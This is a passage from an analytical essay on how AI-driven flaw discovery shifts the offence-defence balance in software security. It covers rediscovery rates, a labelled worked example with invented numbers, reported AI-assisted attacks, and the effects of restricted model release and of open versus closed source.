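Attackers get false results too. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of PHP's emergency patch on 21 October, and most did not work (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). But an attacker can test an exploit on a live site and loses little if it fails, whereas a defender's wrong patch to the benefits site could stop people's payments.

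### What happens when both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes this contest with a formula. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can then expect to have found *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* flaws that the defender missed. The table applies the formula to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides find the same number.

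| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides search a large program more, the attacker gains at first, because two small searches rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who has already found a growing share of the attacker's flaws. If the defender has found 900 of 1,000 flaws, an attacker must find ten to expect one that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to increase searching by both sides, and thought defenders would gain in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

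An inherited program that nobody has extended since 2006 gains few new flaws, so its owner could work through most of the existing ones, whereas the owner of a fast-changing product may never catch up.

The formula also assumes that a flaw stops being a danger once the defender finds it. That simplification may have seemed reasonable in 2019, but repair is now much slower than discovery. *D* should therefore count only the flaws the owner has repaired on its live systems. If both sides find 900 flaws but the owner repairs only 300, the attacker has 630 usable flaws, seven times as many as if both sides had found 100 and the owner had repaired them all. Better scanning tools can therefore leave an owner worse off if its repairs don't keep up.

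### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The formula treats the two searches as independent, and Garfinkel and Dafoe note that more overlap would favour the defender. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found or would soon find.

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers would almost never find the same flaws that defenders find and fix. If so, each fix prevents almost no attacks, and paying people to look for flaws is a poor use of money. Andy Ozment replied the same year with a count from Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, in which Microsoft credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of the flaws.

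In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders publicly discovered 5.76 per cent of them within a year, and fewer than 1 per cent within 90 days. At that yearly rate, a flaw would have about a two-in-three chance of staying out of public view for seven years. The blogger hboeck objected that RAND could not know the true rate without seeing every zero-day that every group held. The objection is sound, because another criminal group could have had the same flaw without anyone publishing it, so RAND's figure is better read as a minimum for how often others find the same flaw.

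In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw before its patch was public. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, but rates varied widely between programs. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper had overstated the rate for Chrome, partly because Google's own testing system had filed some of the duplicates. Herr and colleagues then checked the duplicates by hand.

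| Flaws counted | Share found by someone else |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| A private collection of zero-days, over one year (RAND) | 5.76% |
| Serious flaws in Chrome, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% |
| Serious flaws in Firefox (same study) | 14% |
| Serious flaws in Android, 2015–2016 (same study) | 21.9% |
| Flaws of medium severity or above in OpenSSL (same study) | 3.4% |

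OpenSSL's low rediscovery rate is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws. Heartbleed, one of the best-known rediscoveries, was also an OpenSSL flaw. It went unnoticed for about two years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

Rescorla's argument depends on how many of the flaws defenders fix would otherwise have reached attackers, and none of these studies measured that. RAND started from a private collection of flaws and looked for public discoveries of them. Herr and colleagues compared people who had all reported their findings to the software's maker. Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so nobody can count their discoveries directly.

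Reports from 2026 suggest that different people now find the same bugs more often. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a free program for sharing files between computers, are reported more than once. Lang (2026), a Red Hat engineer, describes several independent groups using language models to find the same flaw while its details were still secret. Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now receives five to ten a day. He adds that most are now correct and that duplicates arrive daily, which had never happened before.

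These are maintainers' impressions, and a third of Samba's bugs is not directly comparable with Herr's 12.7 per cent of serious flaws. Duplicates would also rise simply because more people are looking. But searchers who use the same few models on the same famous programs will probably notice the same things, and attackers can use those models too. (The jump in duplicates on Anthropic's ledger is weaker evidence, since most of them seem to repeat its own findings.)

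If the overlap is nearer a third than a twentieth, Rescorla's argument is much weaker today than in 2005. Delay also becomes more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw while the authority is still arranging its repair. Some developers have concluded that there is no point in keeping AI-found flaws secret. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a case in which a second discovery of a Linux flaw led to early publication.

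Dropping secrecy altogether would go too far. The developer Greg Dahlman, quoted by iTnews, argues that models have made flaws much easier to find but not much easier to patch, and that a shorter period of secrecy would not change this. Bagnall adds that models also make it easier to build an exploit from a published patch, so it matters more that everyone who ships a program releases the fix at the same time.

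### A worked example with invented numbers

The effect of a scan depends on how many repairs reach live systems. The two cases below illustrate this with invented numbers chosen for simple arithmetic. One is a group of internal programs whose single owner repairs them quickly, and the other is a free library that thousands of websites use and rarely update. Each contains 1,000 flaws, of which attackers would find 100 on their own within a year. In each case, a scan finds 600 flaws and programmers repair 500 of them.

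| | Internal programs, one owner | Shared library, rarely updated |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find without help | 100 | 100 |
| The scan finds | 600 | 600 |
| Programmers repair | 500 | 500 |
| Copies that receive the repairs | All | 20% |
| Flaws attackers work out from the patches | 0 | 150 |
| Chance that the list of unrepaired flaws leaks | 5% | 5% |
| Usable flaws if nobody scans | 100 | 100 |
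| Usable flaws after the scan, on average | 55 | 203 |

The single owner leaves 500 flaws open, and attackers would find a tenth of them, or 50. The risk that the owner's list of 100 unrepaired flaws leaks adds about five more on average. Attackers learn nothing from the owner's patches, because nobody outside sees them. The scan therefore cuts the number of usable flaws by almost half. If the list does leak, though, attackers have 140 usable flaws, more than if the owner had never scanned.

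For the library, a website that installs every patch also ends up with about 55 usable flaws. A website that installs none has about 240: the 100 that attackers would have found anyway, 135 that they worked out from the patches, and about five from the possible leak. With only a fifth of sites up to date, the average is 203, twice as many as before. The scan would help the average site only if at least about three quarters of sites installed the patches.

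The result changes if attackers have better tools and would find 400 of the flaws on their own instead of 100. The single owner's scan then cuts the usable flaws from 400 to about 203, a much larger reduction. For the library, the average rises only from 400 to about 435, and the scan helps once about a third of sites install the patches. As attackers' own searches improve, refusing to scan protects an owner less.

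The averages also don't reflect that an attacker may need only one flaw. If a small program has ten flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent. Repairing five flaws reduces it to 41 per cent, and repairing nine reduces it to 10 per cent. Half the repairs therefore remove little more than a third of the risk. An owner with a limited budget would do better to repair nearly all the flaws in one exposed program than half the flaws in each of two.

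### What attackers have done so far

Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used two, or 0.45 per cent. Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The figure is decent evidence against the fear that criminals would immediately use most of what the models found. Attackers use a small share of published flaws from any source, because they need only a few.

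The figure shows little about whether the models are dangerous, since defenders may have patched the flaws before attackers exploited them. The list leaves out the thousands of findings that Anthropic has yet to report, flaws that attackers found and kept secret, and flaws found with other companies' models, such as the ones in PHP and Java. Investigators also sometimes discover an attack long after it happened.

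Mandiant estimates that exploitation precedes the patch by an average of seven days, but a few very early attacks can pull a mean down a long way. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, yet an owner who installed patches within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten. So the average doesn't show that patching quickly is pointless, or support Czarniak's reading that flaws are "often" exploited a week before the patch. It does show that some attacks come before any patch, and only other protections, such as isolating the letter reader from the claimants' database, can limit those.

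Attackers have used more zero-days this year. *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (Tarre, 2026) gives Google's totals as 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or about 7.5 a month last year. According to Otto, Google counted about 11 a month earlier in 2026 and then 22 in August alone. August may be unusual, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts change as investigators uncover past incidents. Better detection would also raise the counts. A doubling is still hard to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that AI found the extra flaws.

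There is more direct evidence of attackers using AI. In May, Google reported that several criminal groups had worked together to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source system and had used AI-written code in a failed attempt to exploit it. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of its kind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of AI as becoming "industrial-scale", but a single failed attempt would be weak evidence for that claim.

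Six months later Google had a stronger case. Otto describes a system, apparently run by Russian speakers, that watched widely used software for new patches, worked out what each one fixed and attacked sites that had not installed it. No person directed any stage of the intrusion. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google sells protection against such attacks, but the account is detailed enough to take seriously.

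That system attacked flaws that already had patches, as in the shared library example, so an owner who installed the patches promptly would probably have escaped. It also left many traces because its operators chose speed over stealth, so owners who check their logs have a fair chance of noticing a similar attack. Attackers were already getting faster without full automation. Google says Chinese espionage groups had become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them, which shortens the time between a flaw's publication and its widespread exploitation.

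The authority's public pages are much more exposed to this kind of attack than its eligibility program, because attackers' tools can compare two versions of PHP but not two versions of a program that has only ever run on the authority's servers.

### How much time restricted release buys

Withholding Mythos from the public gave defenders a head start. In its May update, Anthropic warned of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The head start helps only with flaws that owners fix before attackers get similar models.

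Some owners can move that fast. Anthropic reported in the same update that customers had used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. The customers were mostly fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer to fix it. They used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, so they did not need restricted access.

Open-source maintainers were slower. Anthropic said that they took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw, but at that point they had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported, and the average leaves out slower repairs that weren't finished. Users then need time to install the patches. If defenders' lead lasts six months, a company that repairs its own software in weeks can use nearly all of it, but a hospital that needs more than a year to install a patch will still be exposed when the lead runs out.

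Restricting the strongest models probably delays skilled exploit-building more than it delays the search for flaws, because weaker models can already find many of them. No American access scheme covers the Chinese model GLM 5.3, which tied with the best American models in the University of Illinois test.

The Russian-speaking group used both leading commercial models and models running on its own machines. An AI company can cut off a customer, but it can't remove an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, from a computer that already has it. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction no longer protects anyone from the capabilities they share.

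Restricting access to new models for a few months still seems worthwhile for widely used software that updates itself. If a browser maker repairs 271 flaws before attackers get an equivalent model, most users are protected without doing anything. Restriction does much less for the benefits site, whose staff must install each patch themselves and were never likely to receive the strongest models directly. It can also hurt defenders who are left out, as European agencies found in the summer. Access schemes would work better if companies favoured organisations that can repair and distribute software quickly, and judged partners by the patches that reach users.

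### Open and closed source

Publishing source code helps both defenders and attackers look for flaws in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the evidence inconclusive on which side gains more, and AI has strengthened the case for each. Volunteers and companies have scanned PHP and curl for free, which no one will do for the authority's payment module. But anyone can also compare the public versions of PHP before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and the November attacks show that a machine can now do this unattended.

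Closed code gives attackers less to work with, but its owner can't count on it staying secret. Computer Weekly reports that the group behind the Brickstorm malware campaign stole source code and development documents from the companies it broke into, which could help it find new zero-days in their products. If a supplier's code has never had outside scrutiny, a theft like this might expose years of easily found flaws at once. Attackers without the source code can still study the compiled program, as the machines in DARPA's earlier contest did.

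Secrecy, like restricted release, delays attackers, and the delay is valuable if the supplier uses it to scan and repair the code. The authority could ask the supplier of its payment module whether anyone has stolen the source code, when the supplier last scanned it, and how many confirmed flaws are still open. The authority has no reason to publish the source code of its own eligibility program, since outsiders would have little reason to improve it. But it should choose repairs as if an attacker already had a copy, because a contractor's mistake like the one at CISA could give an attacker one.
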